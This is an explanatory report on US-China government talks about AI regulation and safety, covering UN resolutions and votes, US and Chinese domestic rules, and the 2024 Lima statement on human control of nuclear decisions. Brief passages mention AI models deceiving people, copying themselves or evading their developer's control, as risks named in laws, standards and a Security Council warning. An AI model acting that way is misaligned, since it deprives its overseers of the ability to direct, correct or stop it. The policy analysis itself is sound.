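# US-China government talks on AI: regulation, innovation and safety

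## The two governments, the forums and the rules at home

The United States and China are the two leading developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Since 2024 their governments have discussed it at the United Nations and in talks with each other. Much of the discussion is about how much regulation AI needs, whether regulation slows innovation, and who should write it. The rest is about dangers that neither country can protect itself from alone, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks by criminal gangs or other non-state actors (people or groups outside any government), or a loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system.

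Computing power is one current measure of the two countries' weight in AI and of the gap between them. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from a UN panel of scientists showing that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China roughly 15%, which leaves about 10% for all other countries. Companies need this hardware to train frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time. The US government uses export controls (limits on selling goods abroad) to keep the most advanced AI chips from China.

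The shares are only a rough guide to how capable the models are. A company with less hardware can catch up partly by distillation, which means training its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. Abilities also spread across borders through open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

Scholars on both sides doubt that other countries could govern AI without the United States and China. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University argues that no framework can work unless both take part. CSIS, a Washington think tank, takes a similar view of the United States alone in *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*. It argues that the US refusal to support the UN's new AI forum greatly reduced the forum's near-term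 relevance.

### Where the governments meet

Each of the 193 member states has one vote in the UN General Assembly. The Assembly's resolutions on AI are recommendations, so voting for one does not legally bind a government. But the Assembly can also create institutions that continue after the vote.

The Security Council has 15 members and can make decisions that bind every UN member. The United States and China are among the five permanent members, each of which can veto such a decision, so in practice the Council cannot impose an AI rule on either country. The Council also holds non-binding debates in which ministers state their positions, including one on AI in September 2025.

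The newest UN forum is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the UN Global Dialogue), a recurring conference with no binding power. The General Assembly created it by consensus in August 2025, through resolution 79/325, along with the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Scientific Panel), whose 40 members report evidence to the Dialogue. Governments, companies, academics and civil society meet there to discuss safe development, the shortage of AI capacity in poorer countries, and how to make national rules compatible. Its remit excludes military uses of AI, which CSIS read as a sign that states prefer to handle those in separate security forums.

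The UN Global Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026 and will meet again in New York in May 2027. Participants in a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise pointed out that its current mandate ends with that second session, whereas the UN Scientific Panel has a three-year term. The panel's chairs also declined to recommend policies, saying this would politicise its evidence. Global governance of AI, meaning rules, standards or oversight that many states agree on, usually through the UN, would have to build on these rather limited arrangements. Governments also disagree about what such governance would bind.

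Talks between the two governments have no charter and no voting rule. Presidents meet at summits, and ministers and officials meet before and after to work out the details. The outcome can be a treaty, a joint statement, a promise to meet again or nothing in writing. An American president needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate for a treaty, so political commitments are much easier to reach than treaties. No court enforces these commitments, and a government that breaks one mainly loses trust.

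Alongside the official talks, scholars and former officials hold unofficial meetings, known as Track 2 talks, where they can try out ideas at little risk. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy and the Brookings Institution have run a Track 2 dialogue on AI and international security since October 2019. Xiao and colleagues had counted 14 rounds by June 2026.

### How to read two accounts of one meeting

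After a summit, each government usually publishes a readout, its own account of what happened. If there is no joint statement, the two readouts are the closest thing to a record, and they often differ.

The commitments that are safest to rely on are those both governments report in nearly the same words, because officials probably negotiated the wording in advance. A commitment that appears in only one government's readout may still be real, but the other government has not accepted it in public and can easily abandon it. The omission is weak evidence of whether that government agreed, since governments also leave out concessions that would embarrass them at home.

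The choice of verb also matters. "Agreed" is used for a shared commitment, "discussed" only for a subject that came up, and "stressed" for what one side told the other, without indicating the reply. A joint text counts for more than a written readout, which counts for more than a president's remark to reporters, because officials can reinterpret the remark the next day.

The two governments can use the same words and still disagree. "Guardrails" is a loose term for limits on how AI is built or used, and could mean a filter on a chatbot or a ban on a class of weapon. "Human control", the principle that people keep the final decision over AI systems, may refer to nuclear weapons or to AI in general. Translation is also difficult because the Chinese word *anquan* covers both "safety" and "security".

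The English terms have also become confusing since September 2026, when President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (SI). The order gives SI the definition that US law already gives AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). An American official who speaks of SI therefore means AI in general, including ordinary systems, while researchers have long used "superintelligence" for AI that surpasses humans. The two governments also use different names for the talks they agreed on in 2026. Washington calls them the Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue, and Beijing calls them the China-U.S. AI Dialogue.

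Lastly, a commitment made at a meeting is worth more if it comes with dates, named officials and a way for one party to verify afterwards that the other is keeping its word.

### The United States: federal restraint and state laws

Congress has not passed a general law on AI. Older laws, such as those on fraud, hacking and consumer protection, still apply to AI, but policy specific to AI comes largely from executive orders. These orders direct federal agencies, and a later president can revoke them, as Trump did with Joe Biden's order on AI safety.

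In December 2025 Trump issued an executive order to keep national AI rules "minimally burdensome". The order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), says that American companies must be free to innovate if they are to win a race with adversaries, and that 50 sets of state rules make compliance hard, above all for start-ups. An executive order cannot by itself strike down a state law, so Trump told the attorney general to form a task force to sue states, and the commerce secretary to list "onerous" state laws and withhold some broadband funding from states that have them. He also asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override conflicting state laws but spare otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, most data centre matters and the states' own use of AI.

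The attorney general announced the task force in January 2026, in the Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), and the White House sent Congress its legislative recommendations in March. In April the Justice Department moved to join a lawsuit by the AI company xAI against Colorado over its AI law. That law was the only one that Trump's order had singled out, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The case is about discrimination by algorithms and does not test whether a state may regulate catastrophic risk.

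Federal policy on frontier models took shape that spring, after Anthropic made a restricted release of Mythos, a model reportedly able to find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* recounts that the White House briefly considered a government review before release, and that Kevin Hassett, its chief economic adviser, spoke of releasing models only once they were "proven safe". The order that Trump signed on 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), was milder. Under it, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their cyber abilities. Developers may then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order expressly bars reading these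 provisions as authority for mandatory licensing.

Ten days later the government issued an export control directive that blocked non-US citizens from using Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. It lifted the controls only after Anthropic had added safeguards. The standing policy is voluntary, but Washington is prepared to use compulsion when a particular model alarms it.

The general line held through the autumn. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. In October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, listed Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent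 among its members.

The binding American rules on frontier models come from three states. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, New York followed with the RAISE Act that December, and Illinois with SB 315 in July 2026. According to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), their heaviest duties fall on developers that earn more than $500 million a year and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, currently only a few companies. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model contributes to the death or injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as help with a biological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control.

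| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | Optional | Optional | Every year, from 2028 |

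None of the three makes a developer wait for a regulator to approve a model. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, California chose transparency and disclosure over limits on what models can do. California's governor vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. CSIS found that none of the later bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York revived that provision. The laws that passed stay close to what the large companies already do. Zimmermann (2026) reported in *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed even the Illinois bill, with its compulsory audits, before the legislature voted on it.

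It is uncertain how long this arrangement will last. In August 2026 KPMG could not say whether Washington would challenge the three laws. In September a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general asked Congress for federal safety testing that would leave the states their oversight role (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework*, 2026). The Congress elected in November is more willing to regulate than the last one. But any bill would have to survive a presidential veto, according to *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, which favours light regulation.

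### China: permission to launch, and control of content

China has regulated AI through a series of separate measures that bind companies nationwide. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) traces the Chinese, American and European systems to different political and economic outlooks, and these differences affect what each government checks.

China's main regulation for chatbots and image generators is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. A company that offers such a service to the public in mainland China is responsible for what the service produces. It must prevent content that the state prohibits, such as incitement to subvert state power, and must use lawfully obtained training data. If the service could influence public opinion, the company must also carry out a security assessment and register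 its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Registration is formally a filing, but officials examine the model before they accept it, so it works much like a licence.

Labelling rules followed in September 2025. Providers must mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video with both a sign users can notice and data embedded in the file. Online platforms must check for those marks.

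Catastrophic risk is a much smaller part of China's rules. The technical standard that officials published in February 2024 for the security assessment listed 31 risks to test for, nearly all of them about content, discrimination, commercial wrongdoing or individual rights. In its introduction, officials also urged companies to watch for models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help with biological or chemical weapons, but the standard included no tests for these risks. The government-backed AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 of September 2025 discusses loss of control and weapons misuse at more length, but it is voluntary. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to strengthen monitoring of AI risks but does not specifically require developers to assess catastrophic ones.

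A Chinese company therefore faces stricter checks before launch than an American one, though officials look mostly for prohibited speech. The 2023 measures also exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public. The American state laws, by contrast, require large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use only internally. A dangerous capability that emerges in a laboratory months before launch could fall under the Californian law but outside the Chinese measures.

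### The starting positions

CSIS and, on the Chinese side, Xiao and colleagues describe the positions that the two governments bring to these forums.

The Trump administration argues that burdensome regulation slows innovation and weakens the United States in its race with China. It rejects global governance of AI by international bodies and wants other countries to adopt American technology and standards.

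The Chinese government holds that innovation and safety must be balanced, and it wants all states to agree on AI norms and standards by consensus, mainly through the UN. It objects to technological barriers such as American export controls, and it links rule-making to closing the digital divide between rich and poor countries.

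## The first government talks in 2024 and the nuclear statement

The two governments first agreed to talk about AI in November 2023, when President Joe Biden met President Xi Jinping in Woodside, near San Francisco. The White House reported afterwards that both leaders wanted government talks to address the risks of advanced AI, and Beijing listed an AI dialogue among the meeting's results. The leaders announced no agenda or date, and their officials held the first talks six months later.

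### One meeting in Geneva

The delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, senior director for technology at the White House's National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the American side. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. The Americans brought officials from the Commerce Department, which administers the export controls on chips. The Chinese brought officials from the science and industry ministries, the state planning commission and the Cyberspace Administration, which registers chatbots before launch. The delegates knew their countries' rules well, but they ranked below ministers and could hardly have committed their governments to anything new.

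The governments issued separate readouts and no joint statement. Both called the exchange constructive, but each reported only its own complaints. The Americans wrote that they had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" (the People's Republic of China), but gave no example. The Chinese wrote that they had objected sternly to American "restrictions and suppression" in AI, and they called for the UN to be the main channel for governing the technology.

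Neither complaint was likely to get much discussion. American officials had told reporters before the meeting that they would not negotiate over their technology protection policies, which include the export controls. China was just as unlikely to discuss misuse of AI by its own state. The delegations instead compared their approaches to the general risks of AI systems.

The two governments had planned a second round of talks, but it did not go ahead after Trump returned to the White House, according to Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026). The change of president can only be part of the explanation, since Biden stayed in office for eight months after Geneva, but it did remove the people who had run the talks. When Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, they named AI as a promising area for cooperation, but they did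 not agree to start a new government dialogue until May 2026. By then, according to Fudan University, trade negotiators were coordinating the subject, a job that diplomats and science officials had done in 2024.

### The statement in Lima

The most concrete result of this period came when Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents, in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, eleven days after Trump won the American election. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) reports that the two leaders affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to ...".

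That sentence does not mention AI. Its connection to AI comes from the sentences before and after it, in which the leaders affirmed the need to address the risks of AI systems and stressed that military AI should be developed in a "prudent and responsible manner". To "affirm" a need is only to confirm a principle, and neither president promised to do anything by a given date.

There was no joint text, but China's official summary matched the US account on the main point, as the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported at the time. A year later, the UN General Assembly quoted the same words as an affirmation by both countries. By the usual test for readouts, this is about as firm as a commitment gets without a joint document.

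The public record of the negotiation is thin, but it shows that China changed its position. Press reports before the Woodside summit had predicted a pledge on AI and nuclear weapons, but the summit produced none. In early May 2024 Paul Dean, an arms control official at the State Department, publicly urged China and Russia to declare that only humans would decide on nuclear use, as the United States, Britain and France had done. At the briefing in Lima, a reporter noted that China had since refused to sign a text from a conference in Seoul on military AI, which the reporter described as ruling out AI in nuclear launches. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, would not explain why Beijing had changed its position. In the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), he said only that the two sides had not had this agreement at Woodside and now did.

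China's refusal in Seoul suggests that Beijing cared about the forum as well as the content. South Korea, an American ally, had hosted that conference, while in Lima Xi was negotiating with Biden as an equal. The Lima statement's narrow wording may also have made it easier for Beijing to agree.

### What the wording leaves open

Several steps come before a decision to use nuclear weapons. Satellites and radars pick up signs of an attack, software and officers judge whether the signs are real, and planners prepare options. The leader then chooses one, and crews carry out the order. The Lima wording covers the leader's choice but not the detection, assessment or planning before it, any of which a government could hand to an AI system while a human still gave the order.

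A false alarm in September 1983 shows why the steps before a launch decision matter. A Soviet early warning system reported incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the warning was false and reported a malfunction. The Lima statement does not rule out automating his job of judging whether a warning is real.

The gap between formal and actual human control is wider where leaders plan to act on warning of an attack. The United States has long kept the option of launching its missiles before incoming warheads land, and the US Defense Department has reported that China is building a similar capability. A president with a few minutes to decide would formally still be in control but would have little time to question an AI system's assessment.

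American policy already went further than the Lima text. Biden's administration held that a human should stay "in the loop" for both informing and executing decisions on nuclear use, and *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* (Liang, 2024) reports that it reiterated this position that autumn. "Informing" would cover early warning and targeting advice, and "executing" would cover the steps after the order. The policy still permits AI in the process as long as people remain involved. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said in October 2024 that AI would improve nuclear decision-making but must never make the decisions.

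The statement covers conventional weapons only in its sentence about prudence and responsibility, which prohibits nothing. These weapons could still start a nuclear crisis if, for example, an autonomous drone or an AI-guided missile hit a radar or command post that also serves the other side's nuclear forces. The other side might mistake the strike for the start of a nuclear attack.

No outsider can check whether either country is keeping its word. Satellites can count missile silos, but they can't see the software in a command centre, and engineers can change that software the day after an inspection. An inspection thorough enough to show what the software does would also show an adversary how to disrupt it. Sun Chenghao, writing in the collection by Xiao and colleagues, expects little mutual transparency in the near term because nuclear systems are so sensitive and the two sides have little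 trust in each other. Verification may be easier for other kinds of AI agreement.

### A costless declaration or a precedent

Sceptics argue that the two presidents gave up nothing by making this promise. The United States had already adopted a broader rule. There was no sign that China intended to let a machine launch its missiles, and Sullivan told reporters that he saw no imminent risk of anyone doing so. Nobody can check whether the two countries keep the promise, so either could break it without being noticed.

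According to Fudan University, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, believes US-China technology dialogues in general involve a lot of process but little substance. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks AI safety talks have some value for US-China relations, but still wants Washington to tighten export controls.

Defenders of the statement point out that Beijing had never made one like it before, as MPR News' *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) reported. Sullivan argued that the two countries had to begin with basic principles and build from there. He saw a long-term danger in two nuclear powers with advanced AI being unable to agree on "basically anything" in either field. Sun goes further and calls the statement a red line and a foundation for managing military AI.

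The timing supports the statement's defenders. In July 2024 China suspended its nuclear arms control talks with Washington in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan, but four months later it agreed to the nuclear statement. Xi also complained about the export controls at the Lima meeting, and Biden defended them, yet neither made the statement conditional on settling that dispute. The two governments were therefore able to separate one narrow subject from the rest of their rivalry.

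But agreeing to the statement required almost no concessions, so this precedent is weak evidence of whether either government would accept a limit on something it wants to build. The sceptics are right about the American side of the bargain, and probably about the Chinese side too, though China did give up its earlier silence. The statement does give others a public position to quote back at both governments, one that a future leader would find slightly embarrassing to abandon.

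Neither government built much on the nuclear statement at first. Sullivan acknowledged in Lima that he had no assurance from Trump's team that it would carry the agreement forward. In May 2026 the news agency AFP reported that little further cooperation had followed. Two years after the statement, by the American account, Trump and Xi agreed orally on a broader principle of human involvement in military decisions.

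Sun proposes two ways to develop the statement. The two countries could persuade other nuclear powers to adopt the principle and take it to the UN, or extend it to other strategic weapons. They could also divide nuclear systems into steps and work out where AI is dangerous in each. He considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command unrealistic, and thinks both sides should also weigh AI's possible benefits. Studying each step would address the main weakness of the Lima wording, but the two militaries would have to discuss how their command systems work, which is what they are least willing to do.

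### The votes at the United Nations

In 2025, Mexico proposed a resolution on AI in the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons. The UN General Assembly's disarmament committee adopted it by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025, and the United Nations recorded 118 votes in favour, 9 against and 44 abstentions.

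None of the nine nuclear-armed states supported the text. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* reports that China abstained. India and Pakistan also abstained.

In the preamble to *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the UN General Assembly took note of the Lima statement and urged other countries to make similar declarations. But it asked for much more than Biden and Xi had offered. It demanded human control and oversight of the whole command system. It also urged nuclear-armed states to publish doctrines explaining how they would keep such control and ruling out systems that start a decision on nuclear use by themselves. The dangers it listed included shorter response times, hallucinated outputs and intrusion by outsiders.

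| Position | Who holds it | What humans must control |
|---|---|---|
| Lima statement, November 2024 | United States and China | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| National policy under Biden | United States | Informing and executing the decision |
| Long-standing national policies | Britain and France | All actions critical to informing and executing the decision |
| Resolution 80/23, December 2025 | 118 states, none with nuclear weapons | The whole command, control and communications system |

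The American vote is therefore poor evidence that Washington had abandoned human control. Britain and France also voted no, although the resolution cites their policy of keeping humans in control. Nuclear-armed states had other reasons to dislike the text. It describes the total elimination of nuclear weapons as the only absolute guarantee against their use, and publishing the doctrines it calls for could reveal how these states' command systems work. Concern about disclosure may also explain China's abstention, since Beijing reveals little about its nuclear forces.

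The Trump administration also objected more broadly to UN rules. On a companion resolution about military AI, the American delegation warned against "a global governance regime" that would put a critical technology under centralised control. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* treats the vote on nuclear command as part of the same outlook. The two explanations are compatible, and together they suggest that Washington might repeat the principle in a bilateral statement while opposing it in a UN text.

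RSIS, a research school in Singapore, values the resolution mainly as a platform for further discussion of the human role in nuclear command. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3*, from the Indian think tank ORF, finds it limited by great-power rivalry and by the divide between states with and without nuclear weapons. The voting record supports that view, because the only governments that could carry out the resolution did not support it.

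The Assembly also placed the subject on the agenda of its next session, which opened in September 2026, and Mexico continued its campaign. That November, Luna (2026) reported from Madrid in *México busca impedir que IA decida uso de armas de destrucción masiva* that Foreign Minister Roberto Velasco had said humans must always take part in decisions to use weapons of mass destruction.

On 4 December 2026 the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons made a similar appeal, according to the Daily Sitka Sentinel's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). Unlike the Lima statement, their declaration explicitly covers early warning systems. All nine nuclear-armed states, including the United States and China, boycotted the conference.

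## UN resolutions and the American refusal of global governance, 2024 to February 2026

In 2024, the United States and China backed each other's UN resolutions on civilian AI. Two years later, the United States voted against appointing the UN Scientific Panel, which China and many American allies supported. They diverged mostly because US policy changed after Trump returned to office, while China's position changed little.

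### The two resolutions of 2024

The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI on 21 March 2024, after negotiations led by the United States. The American representative told the Assembly that countries must "govern this technology rather than have it govern us" (UN, *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*). Biden's vice president, Kamala Harris, wrote that technology with global impact "requires global action" (*Statement from Vice President Harris on the UN General Assembly Resolution*, 2024).

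China led the next resolution, which the Assembly adopted on 1 July 2024. It dealt with capacity-building, or helping poorer countries get the skills, infrastructure and technology to use AI. Lederer (2024), in *China and U.S. agree on something as Washington supports Beijing-sponsored UN resolution*, reported that China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, thanked the Americans for their "positive role" and called the two resolutions complementary.

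Both resolutions passed without a vote, which means only that no government asked for one. Some governments may have tolerated the resolutions without supporting them, so sponsorship is better evidence of support. China was not among the 55 countries that sponsored the American draft on 11 March, but it had joined them by the time of adoption.

Both resolutions leave out military AI. The main differences between the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), led by the United States, and the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), led by China, are these:

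| | American-led resolution (78/265) | Chinese-led resolution (78/311) |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | A long list, including tests before release, incident reports from users and labels on AI-generated content | General support for safe, secure and trustworthy AI |
| Human rights | States should stop using AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law | States should respect human rights |
| Help for developing countries | Technology transfer, technical assistance and financing | The same, plus joint laboratories and training centres |
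| Role of the UN | Helping countries reach a global consensus on safe AI | A central role in development cooperation |

The last row is surprising given what came later, because the American-led text covers governance more fully than the Chinese-led one and stresses the urgency of a global consensus on safe AI. Fu told reporters that China wanted to highlight the UN's central role in governing AI, but the Chinese-led text gives the UN a "central and coordinating role" only in development cooperation. Beijing may have softened its wording to win American support, but the public record doesn't establish whether it did.

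The Biden administration's resolution also left each country to write its own rules instead of proposing a world regulator. It encouraged states to adopt safeguards "while implementing their distinct national regulatory and governance approaches". It treated safety measures and innovation as compatible, and asked for risk testing that promotes innovation.

The two governments could support the same wording but interpret it differently. Ten days before the Chinese resolution passed, the US Treasury proposed limits on American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing. Fu called these limits sanctions and said they did not foster the "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" the resolution called for. But American diplomats had put nearly the same phrase into their own resolution in March, and evidently did not think it ruled out investment limits or export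 controls.

### A panel and a forum with few powers

In September 2024, while Biden was president, UN members agreed to create the UN Scientific Panel and the UN Global Dialogue. According to CSIS, an advisory body had proposed the panel, modeled on existing UN bodies that assess climate change and atomic radiation. Spain and Costa Rica then led months of negotiations over the details. The explicit exclusion of military AI came late, in a draft of 24 June 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*.

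The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), on 26 August 2025. Under the resolution, the UN Scientific Panel reviews existing research and writes one summary report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The panel has no right under the resolution to test a model, enter a laboratory or demand information from a company. The UN Global Dialogue meets for up to two days a year, and its chairs write a summary afterwards, so governments do not have to negotiate a final text. The UN must support both bodies from existing resources, supplemented by voluntary donations.

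The chairs of the 2027 session are to consult governments on "common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. A government that wants no global rules could reasonably see even non-binding understandings as a step towards them.

China supported the resolution as part of the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries. According to the UN account of the meeting, Iraq's delegate, speaking for the bloc, said the group had shown "considerable flexibility" in the negotiations and still expected robust capacity-building. The bloc had probably wanted a stronger text.

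The American delegation let the AI resolution through without demanding a recorded vote. It was willing to stand alone, since at the same meeting it demanded a recorded vote on a routine text about UN cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and cast the only vote against it. The delegation may have thought the new AI bodies were harmless because their mandate was weak, or the White House may not yet have decided how hard to fight them.

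### The Security Council debate of September 2025

Four weeks later the United States took a much harder position. South Korea, as president of the Security Council that month, convened a debate on AI on 24 September. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the Council that the United States totally rejected all efforts by international bodies to "assert centralized control and global governance of AI", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*.

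The UN transcript, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), records his reasons. He argued that broad over-regulation encourages centralisation, stifles innovation and makes it more likely that someone will use AI "for tyranny and conquest". He called concern about "so-called existential risk" an ideological fixation that impedes progress. He proposed instead that allies and trading partners build their own AI systems on American technology, obtained through deals with Washington.

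Kratsios gave no example of a rule that had slowed innovation or of an international body that had tried to take control of AI. He did accept that improper use of AI could weaken deterrence, destabilise relations between states and reinforce "systems of political control", probably a reference to China. He disagreed with most of those present about who should deal with the dangers and whether the largest ones are real.

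The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio had just described those dangers to the Council. He warned that AI could surpass most people at most cognitive tasks within five to ten years, and that researchers do not know how to make such systems reliably follow instructions. He wanted governments to plan for a loss of control even if the probability is small. Kratsios called the risk ideological, which did not address Bengio's point that researchers can't yet make these systems reliable.

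Ma Zhaoxu, China's executive vice foreign minister, took almost the opposite position from Kratsios on institutions. He said China supported the UN "in playing a central role in global AI governance", and he welcomed the UN Scientific Panel and the UN Global Dialogue. He also said that AI should remain under human control and that countries should prevent the emergence of lethal autonomous weapons that operate without human intervention. He asked the Security Council to pay attention to misuse of AI by terrorists, extremists and international criminal networks.

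Much of Ma's speech was about access to technology. He condemned "high fences around a small yard", adapting the Biden administration's phrase for its own export controls, and promised developing countries 200 training programmes on AI and the digital economy. He wanted governance based on "broad consensus", which would give China a large say over any global rule. He did not offer any limits on Chinese developers or outside checks on their models.

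CSIS reads Beijing's support for the UN as a way to weaken American leadership in AI and gain influence while Washington withdraws. The evidence fits that reading, since China's stated principles align with its commercial interests. American principles and interests also align, since the United States wants its technology to become the global standard and would lose from rules written by other countries. Neither government's motives show whether its proposals are good.

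Russia also dissented in part. Its delegate doubted that the Council was the right place to discuss AI, because Western states are overrepresented there. But he wanted the UN as a whole to coordinate AI policy and welcomed the two new bodies. China, by contrast, called the Council's role "indispensable".

Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN secretary-general's envoy for digital and emerging technologies, denied Washington's claim that the UN was trying to take control of AI and said that regulation stays with states. He saw room for American leadership in the process, according to Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*. Resolution 79/325 supports his account, since neither of the bodies it created can regulate anything.

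Some speakers did want more than the resolution provides. Panama's foreign minister called for an international regulatory framework for developing and deploying AI. Secretary-General António Guterres asked for "coherent global regulatory frameworks", though he then spoke mainly about military uses and international law. American officials were therefore wrong about the UN's powers, but right that some speakers wanted international regulation.

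The UN launched the Global Dialogue the next day without the United States. Microsoft and Meta took part, CSIS notes, and Meta encouraged other countries to follow the Trump administration's plan for AI. American companies can present their own views in the forum, but they can't negotiate for their government. The US absence also fits poorly with the administration's stated aim of countering Chinese influence in international bodies.

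### Trump's proposal on biological weapons

Trump had sounded quite different when he addressed the General Assembly on 23 September, the day before Kratsios spoke. He said his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, by developing an AI system to verify that countries comply. He also said he hoped the UN would play a constructive part.

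The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 and has no inspectorate. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement that would have created one, arguing that inspections would miss cheating and expose commercial and defence secrets. AI might avoid part of that problem, because a system could search scientific papers, trade records and satellite images for signs of undeclared work without anyone entering a building. But vaccine factories and weapons programmes can use much of the same equipment, so someone would still have to investigate suspicious patterns on site. Governments would also have to trust both the software and whoever ran it.

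The offer is compatible with Kratsios's speech, because Trump wanted to use AI to police weapons and did not propose any oversight of AI. It also shows that the administration can accept international checks, at least in principle, when it takes the danger seriously. Bengio told the Council that any agreement on AI itself would need similar verification technology, since countries may not trust each other.

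Trump gave no design, budget or date, and Kratsios did not mention the plan in the Council the next day. That autumn the United States told the Assembly's disarmament committee that AI would "increase confidence in arms control agreements", but this general claim did not commit anyone to building a system. By February 2026 there was no public sign of a working one. The convention's members normally decide by consensus, so any one of them could block adding a finished system to the treaty.

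### The vote on the scientists

The United States let resolution 79/325 pass in August but objected when the UN began to carry it out. Guterres had recommended 40 experts for the panel, chosen from more than 2,600 candidates. On 12 February 2026 the American representative demanded a recorded vote on appointing them. According to the UN, she called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and told the organisation to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid rather than try to "regulate or stifle" new technologies.

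The Assembly appointed the experts by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay opposed. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to Russia's nominee. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did China and Russia. The vote showed Washington's isolation, but 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote, so it is not evidence of worldwide enthusiasm for the panel.

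A panel with so little power could hardly stifle a technology. A better argument for the American vote is that scientific assessments can lead to rules. The UN's climate panel has no regulatory power, but governments have relied on its reports when negotiating climate treaties, so opponents of global AI rules have some reason to worry about a similar body for AI. But evidence about risks is also useful to governments that want to regulate only at home, or to decide that they don't need to regulate.

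Although the United States voted no, the panel has two American members, as the Indiana newspaper The Republic reported. It also has two Chinese members, and the resolution allows no country more than two. They serve as individuals and do not represent their governments. China's delegate urged the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue", a priority Beijing had also pressed in 2024.

### What the two governments signed in New Delhi

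Eight days after the vote, Kratsios led the American delegation at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, one of a series of international AI summits held outside the UN. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) repeated, "We totally reject global governance of AI," and argued that governance "must be local" because it should serve the needs of particular people.

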